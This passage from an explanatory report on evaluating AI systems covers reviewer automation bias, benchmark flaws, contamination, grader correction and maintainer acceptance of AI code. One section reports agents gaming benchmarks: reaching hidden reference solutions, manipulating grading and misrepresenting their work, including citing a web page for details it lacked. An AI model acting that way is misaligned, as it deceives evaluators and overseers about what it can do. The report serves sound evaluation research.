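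Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than the sceptics and were less accurate overall. It would be rash to staff a review team with sceptics on this evidence, because they also rejected more correct figures, and a test in which four of seven answers are wrong favours people who are quick to reject answers. If most outputs were right, these false alarms would matter more.

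The kind of error also made a large difference. Participants caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Nobody did the task without an AI answer, so the experiment can't separate the influence of that answer from the difficulty of the tables.

Reviewers of AI work often lack the knowledge to check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of such reviewers. Both used questions with two possible answers, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

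In the first study, 192 people answered each of four questions, discussed it with a language model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. They had only a limited ability to tell when the model was wrong. Based on the average shifts in confidence that Recchia and colleagues measured, a participant who began undecided would have ended about 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong.

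The second study gave people far better conditions. It had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They recorded how sure they were before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after the research. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as the group with it scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%.

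After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. Hard questions may also have misled people without any help from the AI, since the easily found web pages may support the wrong answer on questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. Ten people worked without an AI answer and scored 73% on average, but ten is too few to show whether this happened. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the other participants, and another two did little better than chance.

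People with these scores could still be poor evaluators. Someone who adopted the AI's answer every time would get 75% of the questions right, but would also conclude that the AI was never wrong.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have far more relevant knowledge than those freelancers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

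Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered suggestions. If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, it came to about 23 points on each. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experiment of its kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

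| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap comes from the loss of good help. To isolate the bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) includes such a comparison. Doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. At the second rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would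 have occurred anyway, because the doctor and the AI made the same mistake independently. The remaining eight or so might be due to automation bias, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing whether they accept its recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

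### Where the bias is weak or absent

Some studies find no automation bias when experts work on their own kind of task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of AI systems that show users the reasons for their recommendations. Among the studies that found automation bias, five used online crowd workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with domain knowledge but gave them a task unlike their real work. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts this way.

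Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in such studies have no incentive to examine the AI's recommendations properly. The evidence on pay doesn't fit this well. Bonuses made no clear difference in either the emissions experiment or the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies. In the second, freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each of 45 correct answers still grew more confident in wrong answers. Knowledge may matter more than incentives. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow wrong advice. The mammogram experiment fits that pattern, but it also shows that much bias can remain even when experts do familiar work.

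Some people err in the other direction by rejecting correct advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, received advice, and could then change their answers. They switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it does not show how often participants would have missed something the AI failed to flag.

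Pathologists also mostly kept to their own judgement in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which had them estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their estimate from one side of an important 25% threshold to the other, in agreement with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is 38 of 560. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

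The most realistic study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found little sign of influence. In this 2026 trial with real patients, some specialists received a chatbot's report before the consultation. A statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling their clinical notes from those of specialists who had received no report. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the reports wholesale, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the trial did not test how they responded to incorrect reports.

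An engineer who reviews an agent's changes to software she maintains has much in common with the experts in these studies. A contractor paid by the item to rate answers on unfamiliar subjects is closer to the crowd workers, and so is the engineer when the agent's work goes beyond what she knows.

### The effect on a measured success rate

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 outputs from an agent, 20 of which are wrong. One reviewer judges each task before seeing the agent's answer and catches 16 of the 20. The other sees the answer first and catches 10. Neither marks a correct output as wrong.

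| | Judges first | Sees the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 4 | 10 |
| Measured success | 84% | 90% |
| True success | 80% | 80% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 5% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but any reviewer who misses errors and raises no false alarms will overstate success. The second reviewer reports a success rate that is only slightly too high, but a failure rate that is half the true one.

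Reviewing more outputs doesn't help. The second reviewer would still report 90% after checking 10,000, and the narrower margin of error would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy. Adding another person who also sees the answer first may not help much either, since both people can make the same errors.

Missed mistakes also distort comparisons between versions of an agent. Suppose a new version makes just as many mistakes but writes more convincing explanations, so the first reviewer catches 10 mistakes instead of 16. The company would then record a rise in success from 84% to 90%, although the agent had not improved. This could happen without anyone planning it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems more persuasive but no more accurate.

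Algorithm aversion lowers the score, the opposite of automation bias. If the second reviewer also failed 10 good outputs, she would report the correct success rate of 80% but misjudge 20 of the 100 tasks. Her figure would be good enough for a yearly average, but it wouldn't help the customers whose refunds never arrived.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct remedy is for reviewers to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis, and that forming one first can make their decisions more accurate. The experiments fit this pattern. The pathologists and the West Point cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and few of them switched to a wrong one. The radiologists rated each mammogram with the suggestion in view, and their accuracy fell sharply. These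 studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave their own estimates first, and this didn't protect them. But in the first study those estimates were right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and a person who has guessed has little reason to resist a confident argument. Making a first judgment probably helps only if the person does some real work to reach it.

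For the airline, that means a reviewer checks the payment ledger and booking record, and notes whether the refund arrived and the return flight is still booked, before reading the agent's closing message. She should keep her first verdict on file even if she later changes it. Some changes will be improvements, as 29 of the pathologists' 67 were, but keeping the first verdict lets the airline count those that were not.

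For open-ended work such as a research report, a reviewer can write down what a good report would have to cover before reading the agent's report, and can read it without the agent's own summary of how thorough it was. This takes longer, so a company may have to do it for a random sample of tasks and accept quicker checks for the rest.

### Hidden sources and planted errors

Evaluators can also hide who or what produced the work, as some reviews of AI-written code already do. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In the emissions experiment, people who liked AI missed more errors, which suggests that the label "according to the AI" influenced them, although they may differ from sceptics in other ways. Hiding the source would remove any trust the label adds, but the answer itself would still influence reviewers, and a recognisable writing style may give the source away.

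Planted errors have a firmer use, because they measure how much a reviewer misses. A company slips some outputs that it knows to be wrong into the queue, along with some that it knows to be right. The results give a catch rate *c*, the share of bad outputs the reviewer fails, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of good outputs she fails. If she fails a share *r* of the ordinary outputs, the true error rate is approximately

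(*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

The reviewer who saw the agent's answers first marked 10% of them as failures, catching half of the bad ones and raising no false alarms. The formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20%, the true rate of bad answers.

The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose all 20 of the agent's real errors broke a rule of the kind that participants in the emissions experiment caught 31% of the time. A reviewer with that catch rate would find about 6 of them. If the company had planted only swapped digits, with a catch rate of 82%, it would estimate about 8 errors in 100 and report a 92% success rate.

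It is less clear whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. In the closest test, by Beck and colleagues, participants who started with three wrong figures were no better at catching later ones, but nobody had told them that those figures were wrong. Telling reviewers promptly about the errors they missed might have more effect.

### Reasons, accountability and training

If reviewers have to explain only their rejections, passing the work becomes the easier choice, much as it did for participants who had to type in a correction. Requiring the same effort for a pass would remove that incentive.

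Reviewers can also give wrong explanations without knowing it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation gave them opportunities to make mistakes. When pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. A reviewer who writes "I checked the ledger" may mistakenly but sincerely believe it, so it is safer to ask her for the transaction number.

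Another approach is to give evaluators the counterarguments. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This did not significantly change overall accuracy. It did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most to an evaluator, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the effect did not recur in their second study, which used a different form of help.

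The experiment with pilots also tested whether telling them that they would have to answer for their performance made a difference. It had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling responsible reduces automation bias but instructions don't create that feeling, or only that careful pilots are more likely to feel responsible.

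Training has a mixed record. In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews did no better than individuals on either. This is a serious gap for people who judge AI agents, because agents often leave failures out of their reports, and a reviewer trained to question what she reads may still not ask what is missing. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after taking a course, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

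Specific warnings look more promising than general education. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), an experiment in which 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease from tissue samples, concluded that such warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) was a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each of its suggestions, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions. The ratings came from three other language models. The doctors may have thought harder about the doubtful cases, or they may simply have followed the ratings, in which case the benefit depends on how accurate those models are.

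An AI system can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that selective prediction reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, or missed cases of illness. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

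### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, addresses automation bias by name. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but probably not the airline's refund agent. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it.

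The experiments suggest that requiring awareness is not enough. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies knew that the AI made mistakes, and the doctors in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI output critically. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Having them work separately may matter more than having two of them, because Skitka and colleagues' two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

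Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company preparing to comply should check the amended timetable.

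## What a benchmark pass shows

Benchmarks rely on programs that check a database. An AI system's confident closing message has no effect on these programs, so automation bias doesn't distort benchmark scores as it distorts human reviews. But a program checks only the conditions written into it, and a benchmark's tasks may differ from the work a company needs done.

### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each problem pairs a report of a real bug or missing feature with the change a human programmer made to resolve it. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent gets the report and a copy of the code from before that change. The agent investigates and edits the code, and after it stops, a program runs tests on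 the result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The agent never sees the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

A customer-service benchmark such as tau2-bench can check a database instead. The agent works for an imaginary company and has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the right actions would have produced. For the airline's cancellation request, the final database would need to show a cancelled Friday booking, a refund and an unchanged return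 flight.

| | Code benchmark | Customer-service benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Resolve a reported bug | Handle a customer's request |
| Environment | The project's code and a command line | A company database, tools and a policy |
| Attempt | The agent edits the code until it stops | The agent talks to the customer and changes records |
| Grader | Hidden tests | Comparison with the expected database |
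| Score | Share of problems passed | Share of requests passed |

The score depends on the set-up as well as the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its test environments, its limits on how much text a model could process, and its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it their results. Scores rose significantly although the models were the same. Testers also sometimes use different sets of problems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, while the published result for GPT-5 covered 477 problems and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489.

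Chance also affects scores. If an agent passes 70% of Epoch AI's 484 problems, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a one-point lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

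pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that handles a certain refund correctly 80% of the time has an over 99.9% chance of getting it right at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only a 33% chance of getting it right all five times.

These formulas apply to a single task. To score a whole benchmark, an evaluator works out the measure for each task and then averages, because two agents with the same overall success rate can differ greatly in consistency:

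| | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

The agent in the top row would be much easier for a company to work with, because the company could learn which tasks to keep for its staff.

In practice, evaluators don't know *p*, so they estimate pass^2 and pass@2 by counting pairs of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task. Those attempts make 28 possible pairs. Both attempts succeeded in 15 of the pairs, so pass^2 is about 54%. At least one attempt succeeded in 27 of them, so pass@2 is about 96%.

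The right measure depends on whether failures can be discarded. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let an agent try a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, so pass@k suits her case. The airline's customers each get one attempt, and the airline has to deal with every failure, so it should use pass^k.

Grader errors can also inflate pass@k. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, but each attempt has a 5% chance of being wrongly marked as a pass. With ten attempts, it will record at least one pass about 40% of the time.

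### The inference from score to usefulness

Suppose a manager reads that an agent scored 70% on a code benchmark and concludes that it could take over 70% of her team's bug fixes. She has assumed that:

- the agent did what the task required whenever it passed, and didn't whenever it failed
- it passed by using the ability that the task was meant to test, so it would do as well on similar problems it had never seen
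- this ability is what her team needs.

If a benchmark's tasks are faulty, passes and failures may not show whether the agent completed them correctly. An agent can also pass without the ability being tested, by using memorised answers or shortcuts. Even an agent with that ability may produce work that a user's team would reject.

### Faulty tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench included unfair problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each problem, and the 500 that survived became the new benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. It had re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

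- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. In one case the tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that lacked a function of that name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
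- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the problems that OpenAI did not re-examine may contain more faults. An agent that solved all the problems except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so real improvement could raise it only slightly further.

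OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which uses the same method with longer and more realistic tasks. Over a period of eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports what happened when the company audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged it before looking at the AI analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, with four main kinds of fault:

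- The tests are too strict and reject solutions that work.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The instructions are misleading, either because they point towards the wrong behaviour or because they contradict the tests.

Tests that cover too little raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The two reviews also differed most on this fault. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. An overly strict test is noticeable because good solutions keep failing it, but finding a lenient one requires thinking of a bad solution that would pass.

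OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its estimate of how many tasks are faulty could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Researchers have also found faulty tasks outside programming, in the airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

By this estimate, an agent that passed every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. Lenient tests can explain part of the difference, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements can explain a little more. The rest may come from agents that already knew the answer or found it during the test.

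### Answers that the model has already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, which can include a benchmark's problems and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. An agent that has memorized the human-written fix for a bug can pass without being able to fix a new one.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

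OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 turns to find a wording that drew out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement. This shows that they had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

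A company can avoid most contamination by writing its own test tasks and keeping them private. The airline could build some from old customer requests that it has never published.

### Passes that agents did not earn

An agent can also pass by finding the answer during the test or by exploiting a weakness in the grader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 runs that received full marks on five benchmarks. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test, and the share of such passes the "integrity gap".

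Some unearned passes are also violations, which many researchers call reward hacking. A run counts as a violation only if it contains evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the task, manipulated the grading or misrepresented its work, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Without such evidence, the grader may be at fault. In one run that received full marks, for example, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one. In another, the agent fetched a web page that returned only its introduction, then claimed that the page confirmed details that did not appear in that text.

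A program first scanned each run for warning signs. An AI judge then classified the run, another AI judge challenged the verdict, and a different model settled any disagreement. On SWE-Bench Pro the share of passed tasks with a violation changed dramatically from model to model:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
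| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts here if any of the model's passing attempts involved a violation, so the percentages are higher than the share of attempts with a violation. Most violations involved a reference solution that the agents were not supposed to reach.

Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in violation rates in the newest models to better behaviour. The runs came from existing evaluations in which agents had different degrees of access to outside material, and a change in access might explain part of the fall. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of it. Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

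How often an agent breaks the rules depends heavily on the opportunities a benchmark offers. GPT-5.6-Sol had violations on 68% of the tasks it passed in SWE-Bench Pro but on 13% in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Luo and colleagues also cite an audit by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because agents could see how the scoring worked only in the first.

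The verdicts themselves deserve some caution. Two of the researchers classified 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The AI judges matched them on all 31, but the other eight were presumably the difficult cases, and they had no agreed answer to check the judges against.

Repairing a benchmark takes more than blocking a known shortcut. In one task, the researchers closed the route that an agent had used and confirmed that the same steps no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, however, an agent reached the protected material through an extra copy. The researchers removed that copy and ran the task again, and an agent passed legitimately. In another task, three models had passed by obtaining the answer. After the repair, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

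### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, she can estimate the true success rate from the score. She needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

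Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an agent scores 70% with a grader whose sensitivity is 0.95 and whose specificity is 0.70. The true rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 62%. In 100 tasks, that means about 62 real successes, of which the grader passes 58 or 59, and about 38 failures, of which it passes 11 or 12. (This is the planted-error formula for human reviewers, rearranged to count successes instead of errors.)

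The estimate is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. If the specificity were 0.60, the true rate would be about 55%, and if it were 0.80, about 67%. Dividing by 0.65 also makes the margin of error about one and a half times as wide. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so the true rate can't be calculated from its pass rate.

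Specificity can also differ between agents because they fail in different ways. Suppose a second agent scores 74% on the same benchmark, higher than the first, but is better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests, so the specificity for its work is only 0.50. Its true rate is about 53%, which is lower than the first agent's, but an evaluator who applied the same correction to both would still rank the second agent higher.

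To measure specificity, a reviewer has to check a sample of each agent's work thoroughly enough to know which attempts really failed. The sample should include attempts the grader marked as failures, because the reviewer can't estimate sensitivity without them.

### What software maintainers would accept

Software that passes its tests may still not be useful. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

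The code came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or asked for changes, and gave a reason for any rejection. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. Nobody told the maintainers which code came from an AI system.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although all of them had once been merged. METR treats this rate as a measure of how strict and inconsistent such reviews are, and divides the AI acceptance rates by it. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its scaled score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

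On average, the models' scaled acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the scaling, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 had much more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. But strictness about style doesn't explain the whole gap, because METR found much the same result when it counted as accepted any change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

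For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR's problems came from only three projects.

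The 24-point gap is less certain than it looks, because METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes and could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Scaling by 55% instead would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and scaling by 81% would widen it to about 30. Either way, the maintainers' verdicts remain well below the test scores.

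METR lists several other limits:

- The agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. With feedback or better instructions, agents might fix many of the faults, so the study doesn't show that they are incapable of acceptable work.
- The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that they normally use. They may also have recognised some of the human changes.
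- METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the AI code.
- The study covers one benchmark and one agent set-up, and newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

Acceptance also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that led the field at their release.

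The changes in this study were also small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. A company that gives its agents larger jobs can't assume that the 24-point gap will apply.

Newer models still fall short on some real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

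### What benchmarks do best

Despite these faults, a benchmark has advantages that other kinds of evidence lack. A company can run the same tasks on every new version of its agent and notice if refunds have stopped working. It can also compare two agents on the same tasks under the same conditions. When the grader checks only code or a database, the agent's own account doesn't affect the result, so an agent that falsely reports a refund fails the task however well it writes. Good writing can win votes, however, on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

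A grader that is equally harsh on every agent may still rank the agents correctly. But to predict how many of its own refunds will go through, a company needs realistic tasks and an accurate grader. It also needs to read some of the passing runs, especially after switching to a new model.

### Measuring the strongest models

A benchmark stops distinguishing between agents once they pass nearly all of its tasks, a problem called saturation. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how this happens. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system completes with 50% probability. If an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, its time horizon is five hours.

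To find that point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent fails. But most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation of the task set in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra adds that there were few very long tasks and that their human completion times were more often guesses than measurements.

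Time horizons are also easy to misread. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models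 were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train models intensively on work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Such work is also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model does work where success is hard to define. For that work, evaluators have to rely on human judgment, despite its biases.

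Another option is to measure what people achieve with a model's help. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This comes closer to measuring usefulness than a pass rate does, because participants could correct the model's mistakes as they would at work. However, the study covers only one task, and its result can be measured by timing the program.

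## What user feedback shows

Users judge an AI system by what they needed on their own tasks, while the people who write a benchmark decide in advance what counts as success. User feedback can therefore help show whether the system met its objectives. How much it shows varies by question, from a lot to almost nothing, depending mostly on whether users were in a position to know the answer.

### Four kinds of feedback

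"User feedback" can mean at least four things:

| Kind | Airline example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The customer gives the chat four stars | How satisfied she felt at that moment |
| Choice between two answers | She picks one of two draft replies | Which she liked better, even if both were bad |
| Behaviour, such as retrying, editing or giving up | She writes again about the same refund | What she did next, for whatever reason |
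| Estimate of help | She says the agent saved her half an hour | What she believes would have happened without it |

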